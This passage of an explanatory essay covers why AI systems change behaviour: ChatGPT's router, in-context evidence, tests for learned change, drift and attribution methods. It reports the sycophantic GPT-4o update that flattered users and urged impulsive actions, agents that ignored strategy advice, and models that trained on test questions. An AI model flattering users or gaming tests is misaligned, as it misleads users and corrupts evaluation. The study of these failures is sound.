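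OpenAI also kept training the router. *Introducing GPT-5* lists the training signals, including when users switched models themselves, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness. Between training runs, the router made situational switches under a fixed rule, but each run could change that rule even if both underlying models stayed the same. For example, if many people switched by hand from the fast model to the reasoning model for tax questions, retraining on those choices could make the router send the next tax question straight to the reasoning model. The person who asked it would then see a new kind of answer without having done anything differently.

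A usage limit could produce a similar effect. Once a user reached it, a smaller version of each model answered the remaining questions. So if a question got a careful answer in the morning and a quick one in the evening, the user might have worded it differently or reached the limit, or OpenAI might have updated the router or one of the models.

Most users could not work this out. Fortune (2025) reported that many had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes complaints that the routing was opaque and unreliable, and suspicions that OpenAI was steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by adding manual modes alongside the automatic one. The Decoder also noted that users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered. That was useful, but it didn't show what caused the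 router to choose that model or how close the choice was.

OpenAI disclosed one switching rule when it announced a change to it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 explain that the router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. After updating the fast model, OpenAI began sending these parts there instead when users had chosen the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. The trigger was still distress, but it now led to a different strategy, so someone who tested the system in September and again in late October could have found opposite behaviour.

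The same notes give an example of a surrounding change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings, and unintentionally reduced it at a third, Extended. Until OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, people who had chosen this longer setting got less thinking than before, though neither a router nor a new model caused the reduction.

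OpenAI has since withdrawn most of the automatic switching. In December 2025 it ended the feature for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast model by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes this to cost. The router had increased the use of expensive models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, reasoning use rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

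In March 2026, automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI then retired automatic switching from the fast model to reasoning for the Plus and Pro plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September 2026. These users now choose how much reasoning they want. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes, according to the same note, so there is still a trigger that users don't control.

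### How evidence builds up in a conversation

A language model can change its behaviour during a single conversation without a router or an update. When examples in the prompt cause the change, researchers call it in-context learning, although it is a form of context build-up and not a learned change.

One account treats it as the weighing of evidence. Suppose an assistant built on a language model reads a running log of the flight. Its usual strategy, A, suits a pilot who wants help when busy. An alternative, B, suits a pilot who prefers to keep the controls. Bayes' rule says how the odds of B against A should change as log entries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ arrive, if the entries are independent of each other under each hypothesis:

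$$\log\frac{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid B)}{P(x_i\mid A)}$$

The first term on the right is the starting point, and each entry then adds its own amount. Say the odds of B start at 1 to 99, and a refused takeover is twice as likely from a pilot who prefers to keep the controls. Each refusal then doubles the odds:

| Refusals in the log | Odds of B against A | Probability of B |
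|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

If the assistant always follows the likelier hypothesis, it behaves the same way through six refusals and changes at the seventh. The seventh refusal carried no more weight than the first, though the pilot may look for something special about it. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the assistant would switch at the fourth refusal, and with 1 to 999, at the tenth. If it instead picks each strategy in proportion to its probability, the change is gradual, and it may occasionally switch early.

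On this account, a language model's behaviour changes as if it were weighing evidence in this way, although nobody gives it these odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested that claim mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. As the number of examples in the prompt, $N$, grew, the model's behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, which is what steadily growing log-odds produce. But the researchers fitted the curve using $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$, with $\alpha$ estimated from the data, so each further example added less to the log-odds than the one before.

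This discount can delay the switch considerably. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and the first refusal still doubled the odds, the log-odds would grow with the square root of the number of refusals, and the switch would come at the 44th refusal instead of the seventh. A person who assumed that each example counted equally would expect the switch far too early.

The paper also studied activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs. Steering shifted the curve, which the paper attributes to a change in the model's belief before it weighs the examples. In the pilot's case, steering that added 2 to the natural log-odds of B would move the switch from the seventh refusal to the fourth. The log and the model's parameters would look the same to the pilot.

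The fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but a weaker test of prediction. The researchers checked their formula against steering strengths that they had left out when fitting it. This shows that the formula can fill in results for missing strengths, but not that anyone could predict the switching point for a new task before running it. They repeated the tests on two other models of similar size, but much larger commercial models may discount examples differently.

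*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) mathematically defines two strategies that differ in which hypotheses they include. A memorizing predictor assigns probability only to the tasks seen in training, while a generalizing predictor assigns it across the whole range those tasks came from. For example, suppose training included only coins that land heads 30 or 80 percent of the time, and a fair coin then produces five heads and five tails. The memorizing predictor, starting with equal probability on its two coins, gives the next toss a 40 percent chance of heads. A generalizing predictor that starts with every bias equally likely gives 50 percent. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the memorizing predictor's estimate has moved to 30 percent, because the 30 percent coin fits the tosses better than the 80 percent coin.

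More evidence has made its prediction worse, even though it updated correctly. To foresee a switch, a person therefore needs to know which possibilities the system can represent and how it weighs them. The paper could specify both strategies exactly because its tasks, such as fitting lines and classifying items, were artificial and the full set of training tasks was known, but nobody has such a list for a commercial chatbot. The paper also deals mainly with why training makes a model more likely to use one strategy than the other, so it explains where the hypotheses come from better than it explains a switch halfway through a conversation.

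Stored memory can carry accumulated context from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's release notes for August 2026 describe temporary chats that by default use no memory, custom instructions or plugins. Repeating a question in a temporary chat removes several possible causes of a different answer at once, so the user can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

### When the evidence arrives and the strategy stays

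Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* that AI agents assigned to train other models very rarely try another strategy when theirs keeps failing. On the evidence account, they should eventually do so. The researchers examined 1,338 attempts in which an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model. They counted a change of training method, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and counted fixing bugs, adjusting the learning rate and reformatting data as execution.

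The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1 percent. The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of the model's parameters on example answers, while Codex CLI usually began with a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small share of them. Even on AIME problems, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than about 11 percent of pairs.

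The researchers then checked whether the agent merely lacked information. They gave Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, a journal of its own experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that reviewed its progress and made suggestions. Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one case the journal showed that the current method had stopped producing gains, and the reviewer repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. Claude Code wrote the program for it but never ran it. The extra help still improved the result. Claude Code closed 75 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the official trained version, compared with 49 percent without the help.

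The agent adopted none of the reviewer's 21 suggestions, but its true adoption rate could still be as high as about 13 percent. That estimate treats the suggestions as independent tests, and the evidence is weaker than that because the reviewer repeated its advice. Stronger evidence comes from copies of a run that the researchers restarted from its midpoint. When they told the agent to switch to a specific alternative, it did so competently and beat the original run on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider its strategy, it reaffirmed the existing one every time.

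So the agent could carry out another strategy, and its context contained evidence in favour of one. It may not have switched because it favoured its default so strongly at the start that a few hours of poor results could not change that. Or it may have treated each poor result as evidence only about the learning rate, not about the method. Lim and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that recent logs crowd out the larger question as the context grows, but their experiments don't separate the two. A third possibility is that sticking with a strategy is sensible when time is short and switching takes substantial resources. The restarted runs count against this, but there was only one per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to switch and what to switch to.

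An agent's sticking with a strategy is poor evidence that the strategy is working. A person supervising such an agent can't rely on it to change course when results get bad, because it may have no trigger for doing so. In these experiments, an instruction that named the alternative strategy worked better than a request to think again. The controlled experiments used one small base model and three runs per configuration. Lim and colleagues also left out newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, because in early trials the models' results varied widely or the models trained on the test questions, so it is unclear whether those models switch more readily.

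## Testing from outside whether the rule itself has changed

Someone who still has Monday's version of the workload assistant can test for a learned change without looking inside either version. They give both versions the same cases, keep all other conditions the same, and record the cases where the two act differently. If each version always gives the same response to the same input, a single disagreement proves that the rule has changed.

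Each test case has to specify the workload score, the phase of flight, the stored refusals and who has the task at the start. The tester should also enter the score directly, because heart-rate recordings would pass through the scoring program, which may have changed too. Under these conditions, the four explanations for Friday lead to different results:

| Cause of Friday's behaviour | Monday's and Friday's versions on the same cases |
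|---|---|
| Training raised the limit to 70 | Disagree at scores between 60 and 70 |
| The approach was always an exception | Agree: both take over at 65 in cruise, neither does on approach |
| Stored refusals raised the limit | Agree whenever both hold the same refusals |
| The new scoring program reads lower | Agree whenever both receive the same score |

Only the learned change produces disagreements. To tell the other three causes apart, the tester can keep one version and vary one thing at a time, for instance by running Friday's version with and without the stored refusals.

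Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. If they agree on 300 randomly chosen cases, they could still disagree on up to about 1 percent of such cases, and ordinary flights may contain few scores between 60 and 70. Comparing overall accuracy instead of individual actions would miss more differences. For *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) deliberately built pairs of simple models that differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points but gave different outputs on 15 to 30 percent of cases.

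### Telling a change from noise

A language model often answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, so two runs can disagree even when nothing has changed. Repeated runs of one version show how much disagreement to expect from chance. Suppose the assistant runs on a language model, and in a certain situation the old version takes over with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$. Two runs of the old version then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the new one with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between versions leaves the square of the real difference:

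$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

The tester needs repeated runs of both versions. Suppose the old version takes over in 50 percent of runs and the new one in 90 percent. The two versions disagree in 50 percent of comparisons, but so do two runs of the old version. A tester who repeated only the old version would therefore see nothing unusual. Two runs of the new version disagree only 18 percent of the time, so the average disagreement between runs of the same version is 34 percent. The remaining 16 points reflect the change.

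Training itself adds noise, as the churn experiments showed. To account for this, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, trained one copy of a small language model further on bad medical advice and a second copy, the placebo, on correct advice with identical settings. They gave each version the same 93 prompts describing medical emergencies.

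The original model recommended urgent care for 29 percent of the prompts. After training on bad advice, the rate fell by between 8.6 and 29.0 points (95 percent confidence interval). After the placebo, which was training on correct advice, the change was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3), though 93 prompts may have been too few to detect an effect. The two intervals don't overlap, which is decent evidence that the content of the bad advice mattered and not just the extra training. The equivalent test for the workload assistant would be to retrain Monday's version on an ordinary week of flights and see how far its threshold moves.

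Ciaperoni and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two versions differ and checks whether the changes go mostly one way. If the assistant's two versions disagreed on 23 cases and the new one was more reluctant in 20 of them, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided toward reluctance about once in 4,000 tries. If the split were 12 to 11, the test would find no significant shift, even though the versions still differed in 23 cases. The test detects a shift in the overall rate, so it can miss a large change in the rule that leaves that rate nearly the same.

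### The prime-number test

Poorly chosen test cases can make people misread a real change. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. Many readers took GPT-4's drop as proof that it had become much worse.

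Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could therefore score 100 percent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking anything. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them not prime. In their view, the default answer had flipped, and neither version could do the task.

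Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent, so the June score fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the March score doesn't. In the revised paper, they attribute part of the drop to the June version responding less to the instruction to reason step by step. Researchers agree that the behaviour changed but still dispute how much ability the March version had. Scoring primes and composites separately from the start would have shown that a change in the default answer was part of the reason.

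### When the old version is gone

Many people lose access to the old version on the day of an update. The best substitute is a set of test cases saved beforehand with the old version's answers. If the system's answers vary, storing twenty answers per case also records how much they varied before the update. Nobody can get the old version's answers to new cases later, so the set should include rare but important situations from the start.

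Without stored tests, a person has to work from the logs of ordinary operation. Decision mining recovers a rule from such logs, and *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) extends it to rules that change. Its program reads a stream of logged events and finds the points where a process can continue in more than one way. After an initial period, by default 200 cases, it fits each point with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that leads to a decision. It then uses the ADWIN detector to monitor how well the tree predicts new decisions, how often the process takes each branch, and the average values of the data. If any of these shifts, or a new kind of data appears, it fits the tree again to recent cases.

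In one test, 5,000 artificial loan applications received a normal check for amounts up to 80,000 and an extensive check for larger amounts. Halfway through, the researchers lowered the limit to 50,000. The program detected the change 505 cases later and recovered the new rule. The delay probably arises because the program monitors running averages, as the Drift Detection Method does, and because the change affects only loans between 50,000 and 80,000. In another test, the researchers added a third kind of check. The program detected the change after 62 cases but fitted a wrong rule, which it replaced only after 1,085 cases.

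On a real log of loan offers, the program refitted its rules 19 times, and the exact limits in them changed every time. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma think the actual rules probably never changed in this log, and they attribute the shifting limits to a lack of data. A new number in a mined rule is therefore weak evidence that the actual rule has changed. Larger loan applications could also trigger a refit by raising the average amount, even if the limit stayed the same.

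Another weakness of log mining is that it can show when and how the workload assistant's behaviour changed, but not which part of the system changed, because the log records the behaviour of the system as a whole. Suppose the log records the score on the cockpit display and who has the task. After Wednesday, the mined rule would change from "take over above 60" to "take over above 70" whether training had raised the limit or the new scoring program had begun to send the assistant a score ten points below the displayed one.

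### Turning disagreements into readable rules

If both versions are available, the tester may find thousands of disagreements, which a pilot can't use directly. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to summarise them with decision trees. The most direct is to label every case "same" or "different" and fit a tree that predicts the label. For the assistant, this might produce "different if the score is between 60 and 70 and the aircraft is not on approach". The pilot learns where the versions differ, but not what either does there or how the rest of the rule works.

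Another option is to fit a separate surrogate, a simple and readable imitation, to each version and compare them. But if the surrogates are decision trees fitted independently, they can contain different questions in a different order even where the versions behave alike, which makes the comparison long and hard to follow. Haldar and colleagues therefore build a joint tree, in which both surrogates share their questions from the top and separate only once one more question could perfectly sort the decisions of at least one version. The assistant's joint tree could begin with "is this the approach?" for both versions, then split into "above 60?" for Monday and "above 70?" for Friday.

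The paper's example compares two types of model trained on breast cancer data, using a surrogate tree to imitate each one. Both trees check whether one measurement is below 116.05. Above that value, one surrogate always gives the same label, while the other gives the opposite label if that measurement is below 118.85 and a second measurement is below 0.1, so this is the region where they disagree. Because the method compares surrogates, it may report differences where the real models agree. An optional step reduces such errors by splitting the tree further in the regions where the surrogates disagree. Across 13 public datasets, the paper reports that the joint tree described differences more accurately or more concisely than the alternatives.

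*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeltaXplainer, which directly describes where two versions of a model trained at different times disagree. The method pools the training data of both versions, labels each case by whether the versions disagree on it, fits a decision tree to the labels, and keeps the branches that predict disagreement. In a synthetic loan example, one of the four resulting rules applied to 1.6 percent of cases and covered applicants with a salary above about 170,825, an education level between 7.17 and 9.17 and an age of at most about 110. A readable rule can also describe cases that never occur. Two of the other rules covered only people older than 109 or 129, because the researchers had simulated a change by shifting the data, including ages.

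The method's success depends on the kind of change. On electricity-price data, with each rule required to cover at least 1 percent of the cases used to fit the tree, Rida and colleagues obtained these averages over ten runs:

| Change to the later training data | Share of disagreements found | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt shift in values | 82% | 7.5 |
| Shuffled values | 51% | 30.3 |
| Slight random noise | 25% | 2.0 |

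With slight noise, the tree still labelled 95 percent of cases correctly, because the versions agreed on most of them. On some of the synthetic loan data, the same setting produced no rules for slight noise, even though the versions disagreed on some cases. An empty report therefore doesn't mean nothing changed. Dropping the 1 percent minimum raised the share of disagreements found in the electricity data from 25 to 39 percent, but required about 60 rules. A change that affects only a rare emergency may easily fall below the minimum, so a tester should check such cases separately.

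These methods suit tables of numbers. Doda and colleagues instead give a language model a sample of inputs with both models' outputs and ask it to describe the differences in words. To score a description, they give it to a second language model along with the outputs of one of the two models being compared, and measure how well it predicts the other's outputs. For decision trees that differed on 20 to 25 percent of cases, the predictions were up to 80 percent correct. Copying the first tree's outputs would be right 75 to 80 percent of the time, so this is little or no improvement.

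The results on disagreements alone are more informative. For one dataset and a simpler type of model, the best descriptions led to correct predictions on 64 percent of the disagreements, but also to wrong predictions on 17 percent of the cases where the models agreed. Overall accuracy for decision trees rose to 90 percent when the describing model was also given the trees' structure. This is clearly better than copying, but it requires access to the models' internals.

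### Running importance scores

Some systems learn after every case, so there is no old version and new version to compare, only a rule that keeps moving. One way to follow it is to track how much the system relies on each input. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, do this by replacing one input with its value from an earlier case and measuring how much the error grows. The method needs the current model, the new case with its correct answer, a store of earlier cases and the previous importance score $\hat\phi_{t-1}$. It then updates the score:

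$$\hat\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\,(e_{\text{swapped}}-e_{\text{true}})$$

Here $e_{\text{true}}$ is the model's error on the real case, $e_{\text{swapped}}$ is its error after the replacement, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the importance reacts. Suppose the workload score has an importance of 0.300 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the assistant acts correctly on the real workload score but wrongly on the replacement, the difference in error is 1 and the importance rises to 0.307. The method outputs a running importance value for each input. After a sudden change, this value takes about 69 cases to move halfway to its new level when $\alpha$ is 0.01, and about 690 when $\alpha$ is 0.001. Fumagalli and colleagues found values of $\alpha$ between these two reasonable.

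The method was tested on synthetic loan decisions. After 10,000 cases, the correct rule switched from depending on salary and age to depending on education and age, and the importance scores quickly changed to match. A second test swapped the values of the two important inputs with those of two unimportant ones, and the scores again changed to match. In a similar swap on real electricity-price data, the scores' accuracy depended on which earlier cases supplied the replacement values. When all past cases were equally likely to be used, the method created combinations of values that no longer occurred, and the scores were wrong. Favouring recent cases corrected the scores.

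*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) requires more computation but measures importance on a more natural scale. For each new case, it starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time in random order, and credits each input with the resulting reduction in error. The running averages of these credits add up to approximately the model's total advantage over always giving the average prediction. In the electricity data, one input had no values for roughly the first 20,000 cases. When values began to arrive, both methods showed the model starting to use them, which a plot of its accuracy alone would not have shown. In a simulated water network, iSAGE made a faulty pressure sensor easy to identify.

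To check iSAGE against known values, Muschalik and colleagues joined several streams of data, each with its own fixed model. When changes were frequent, iSAGE's mean squared error was 0.038, against 0.420 for a method that recalculated everything over the last 1,000 cases and used 20 times as many model evaluations. It is unclear how well this carries over to models that change with every case, because computing the true values for them was impractical. The researchers add that nobody has defined what the true values would be on real streams with hidden changes.

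**Importance can also change because the data changed, even if the rule did not.** Both methods average over recent cases, so they measure the rule and the data together. Suppose the assistant takes over above 60 in cruise and is always right to do so. Replacing the score with a borrowed one causes an error only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of 60. If 10 percent of scores are above 60, this happens $2\times0.1\times0.9$, or 18 percent, of the time. If the airline adds night flights and the share rises to 40 percent, it happens 48 percent of the time, so the score's importance more than doubles under the same rule.

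The rule can also change while the importance stays the same. If learning moves the threshold from a point with 30 percent of scores above it to a point with 70 percent above it, and the rule is always right both before and after, the importance is 42 percent both times. A tester can remove the effect of the data by saving copies of the model at different times and calculating their importance scores on one fixed set of cases. A change in importance then shows that the rule has changed, though some changes to the rule may still leave the importance the same.

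### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that researchers should explain the change between versions of a system instead of explaining each version separately. An explanation of the new version alone can't show which of its behaviours are new. Subtracting the old version's explanation from the new one's shows some differences, but these may be unrelated to the change in behaviour, or might have appeared after any further training, not just this update. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want an explanation to cover both versions and the update between them, and to pass a series of checks, including identical test conditions, a placebo, and an experiment showing that the supposed cause affects the behaviour.

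The assistant's arithmetic supports the criticism of subtracting one explanation from another. After two refusals, $b$ fell from −12 to −13.30, and the assistant stopped taking over at a score of 65. Feature attribution, a common type of explanation, credits each input with how far it moves the output from a baseline. If the output is $0.2w+b$ and the baseline score is 50, a score of 65 gets a credit of $0.2\times(65-50)=3$ under both rules, because $b$ cancels out. Subtracting the two explanations therefore gives zero, although the decision changed. *Delta-Audit* (2025) also subtracts attributions, but it checks the result against the change in the models' outputs. That check would expose the failure here, because the output fell by 1.30 while the attributions stayed the same.

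Comparison is still useful when the explanations contain specific limits. *ReasonX* (2026) compares the rules that apply to one case before and after retraining. In its example, the rule behind the decision changed only slightly, in an upper limit on capital gains, but some of the earlier conditions for getting a different decision no longer fully held. Someone who had acted on the old advice might have failed to meet the new limit.

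The medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues also starts with subtraction. For one prompt, an attribution for the retrained model ranked "headache" as the most influential word. Subtracting the original model's attribution showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most, and this held in three repetitions of the training. The researchers acknowledge that this result is only a correlation, and they then test causes by copying internal signals from one version of the model to the other.

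The paper also responds to the objection that testing behaviour is enough, arguing that an explanation can anticipate future changes and guide a repair, while testing can't. Its experiments give more support to the claim about repair, because they include a partial repair but don't compare how well explanations and further tests predict the next change. Another objection is that methods for comparing versions already exist, and the paper replies that they lack common standards. That seems fair, but the idea of explaining the difference directly is older than the paper suggests. In 2023, DeltaXplainer fitted its rules to the cases where the two versions disagreed, though it didn't account for the cause of the update and worked only on tables.

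A person without access to a model's internals can meet some of the proposed standards. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that matched prompts and repeated runs need no such access, and that a placebo needs only a suitable extra version of the model, which the provider would have to supply. Outsiders can also experiment with the inputs. To test the finding about "mild", they could delete the word from every prompt and run both model versions again. If the gap in urgent-care recommendations shrank, the word would be part of the cause.

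## Tracing a learned change to its data and to parts of the network

Suppose a comparison of the two versions has shown that Friday's behaviour was a learned change, because training had raised the assistant's limit from 60 to 70. To decide whether to keep the new limit, an engineer still needs to know why training raised it. The new limit may be better if pilots in general prefer to keep the controls at a score of 65, but it probably isn't if the change came from one crew refusing every takeover during an unusual exercise. The engineer can look for the reason in the training data or in the trained network.

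### What changed in the data

A drift detector signals that the data changed and roughly when, but doesn't describe the change. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, proposed describing the change with examples. Their program shows typical cases from one period next to similar cases from the other, so that a person can see what is different.

The program takes in a stream of dated records, which a drift detector has divided into periods. It trains a classifier to guess from a record's contents which period the record came from. With two periods, if the classifier gives a record $x$ a probability $q$ of coming from the earlier one, the record's "identifiability" is:

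$$i(x)=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Identifiability is 0 for a record that could equally well come from either period and 1 for a record that could come from only one. At $q=0.9$ it is 0.53. A record may score 1 just because it occurred only once, so Hinder and Hammer multiply identifiability by how common such records are and look for the peaks of the product. The program then pairs each peak with a counterfactual, here a real record from the other period, choosing pairs that keep the total distance small. It outputs a short list of pairs with their differences marked.

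They tried the method on Australian electricity records, split at 2 May 1997, when a new national market let New South Wales trade power with its neighbours. The pairs differed in two of the five features, Victoria's demand and the power transferred between the states. This correctly describes the records, but the dataset had only constant placeholders for these two features before the split, so the method may mostly have detected where the placeholders ended.

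Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, turned this into a general scheme. For any set of cases $A$ and time window $W$, Bayes' theorem gives:

$$P(X\in A\mid T\in W)=\frac{P(X\in A)}{P(T\in W)}\,P(T\in W\mid X\in A)$$

The fraction contains nothing about how the data and the time are related, so all the information about drift is in the last factor. A model that predicts a record's date from its contents estimates that factor, so any method for explaining a model's predictions can also explain drift. For example, if each of the assistant's records holds a heart rate and a workload score, Wednesday's new scoring program pairs the same heart rate with a score ten points lower. In a busier week, the scores alone might look the same as before, but a model given both values could still predict the records' dates.

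Explanation methods differ in what they show about a change. In the paper's example, a zoo replaces its red foxes with gray ones, and a webcam records the change. A method that marks important parts of a picture would highlight the fox, but wouldn't show whether the fur changed colour or the foxes disappeared. A counterfactual would show a gray fox in place of the red one. A third method lists the features that matter most across all records, which suits a network of sensors better than a collection of photographs.

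Even with one method, drift has no single right explanation, because the records don't show which earlier case corresponds to which later one. Suppose that before Wednesday half the workload scores were 40 and half were 60, and afterwards half were 50 and half were 70. Every pilot's score may have risen by ten, or the calm pilots' scores may have risen from 40 to 70 while the busy pilots' scores fell from 60 to 50. The scores fit both explanations, but a program that looks for the closest pairs will choose the first because it involves smaller changes. In another of Hinder and Hammer's tests, handwritten 1s and 3s were replaced by 7s and 8s, and the program tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s because they look alike, although no 1 had turned into a 7. Hinder and Hammer call the problem ill-posed and say that deciding how to react to drift takes expert insight.

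### Which examples moved the rule

A description of drift covers everything that changed in the data, including changes that had no effect on the learned rule. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. The most direct method is to leave out one example, retrain and see how the behaviour changes.

Leaving out one refusal at a time can mislead even for the assistant. Suppose the week's log holds three refusals at a score of 65, and the training program processes them overnight, one after another, with the same large learning rate as in the earlier arithmetic. The parameter $b$ falls from −12 to −13.72, and the threshold rises to 68.6. If any one refusal is left out, the threshold still rises to 66.5, so the assistant still leaves the task alone at 65. Judged by that decision, no single refusal made a difference, although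 the three together caused the whole change. If the log had held only two refusals, the assistant would have taken over at 65 again with either one left out, and each refusal would have been credited with the whole change.

It helps to measure the effect on $b$, which moves gradually, instead of on the decision. But nobody can retrain a large language model once for every example, so practical methods usually estimate the effect from gradients. One common approach follows the training run and adds up, for each time $t$ that the run used an example $x_j$, how far that step moved the output $f$ of interest:

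$$\text{influence}(x_j)\approx-\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(x_j,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at that point, $\ell$ for the training error and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. For the assistant's three refusals, the influences on $0.2w+b$ are −0.73, −0.57 and −0.43. The refusals were identical, so the first has the largest influence only because it came first. Leaving it out would change $b$ by just 0.43, because the other two would then have had larger effects. How much an example's update changed the result is therefore different from how much the result would differ without that example, and a person reading an attribution score needs to know which one it measures.

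Searching the training data for the topic of the new behaviour takes less work but can fail completely. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model that had learned to prefer cats from seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. A search for "cat" would not have found those sequences. Kassem and colleagues instead found an internal signal linked to the preference and looked at which texts activated it most strongly. These contained cat words and also number patterns that closely matched the training sequences.

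This suggests which data may have produced the behaviour, but it doesn't measure any example's influence. By default, the collection of texts also included the model's own training data. The paper reports similar results overall without that data, but a person who lacks it can't identify the particular examples responsible. Confirming the connection would take a training run without the suspected sequences. Such a run is feasible for whole datasets, and Ciaperoni and colleagues did an experiment of this kind when they trained a placebo model on correct medical advice.

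### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Tracing a learned change to its source can be difficult even for the company that ran the training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. The new prompt dampened the learned behaviour without changing the model itself, and only the rollback removed it.

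The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

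Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but two such changes can together make a model more flattering. Suppose the old rewards put an honest answer 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each change favours the flattering answer by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards flattery. Removing either change would have prevented this, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

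OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their responses. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because the users seemed to like it. The A/B tests probably shared a weakness with the new reward signal, since people who reward flattery in training are likely to reward it again in testing.

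OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, dated 2 May, names more factors, but OpenAI describes the explanation there as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". OpenAI also saw some cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Context build-up may therefore have added to the learned change for some people.

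The timing is strong evidence that something in the update was responsible, but the evidence that the thumbs ratings were the cause is much weaker. Neither account reports the obvious test, a training run that left out only the ratings. Testing every combination of feedback, memory and fresher data would have taken eight runs, and OpenAI may have done some of them without publishing the results. The published explanation is only a plausible judgement by people with access to the training data.

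### One dictionary for two networks

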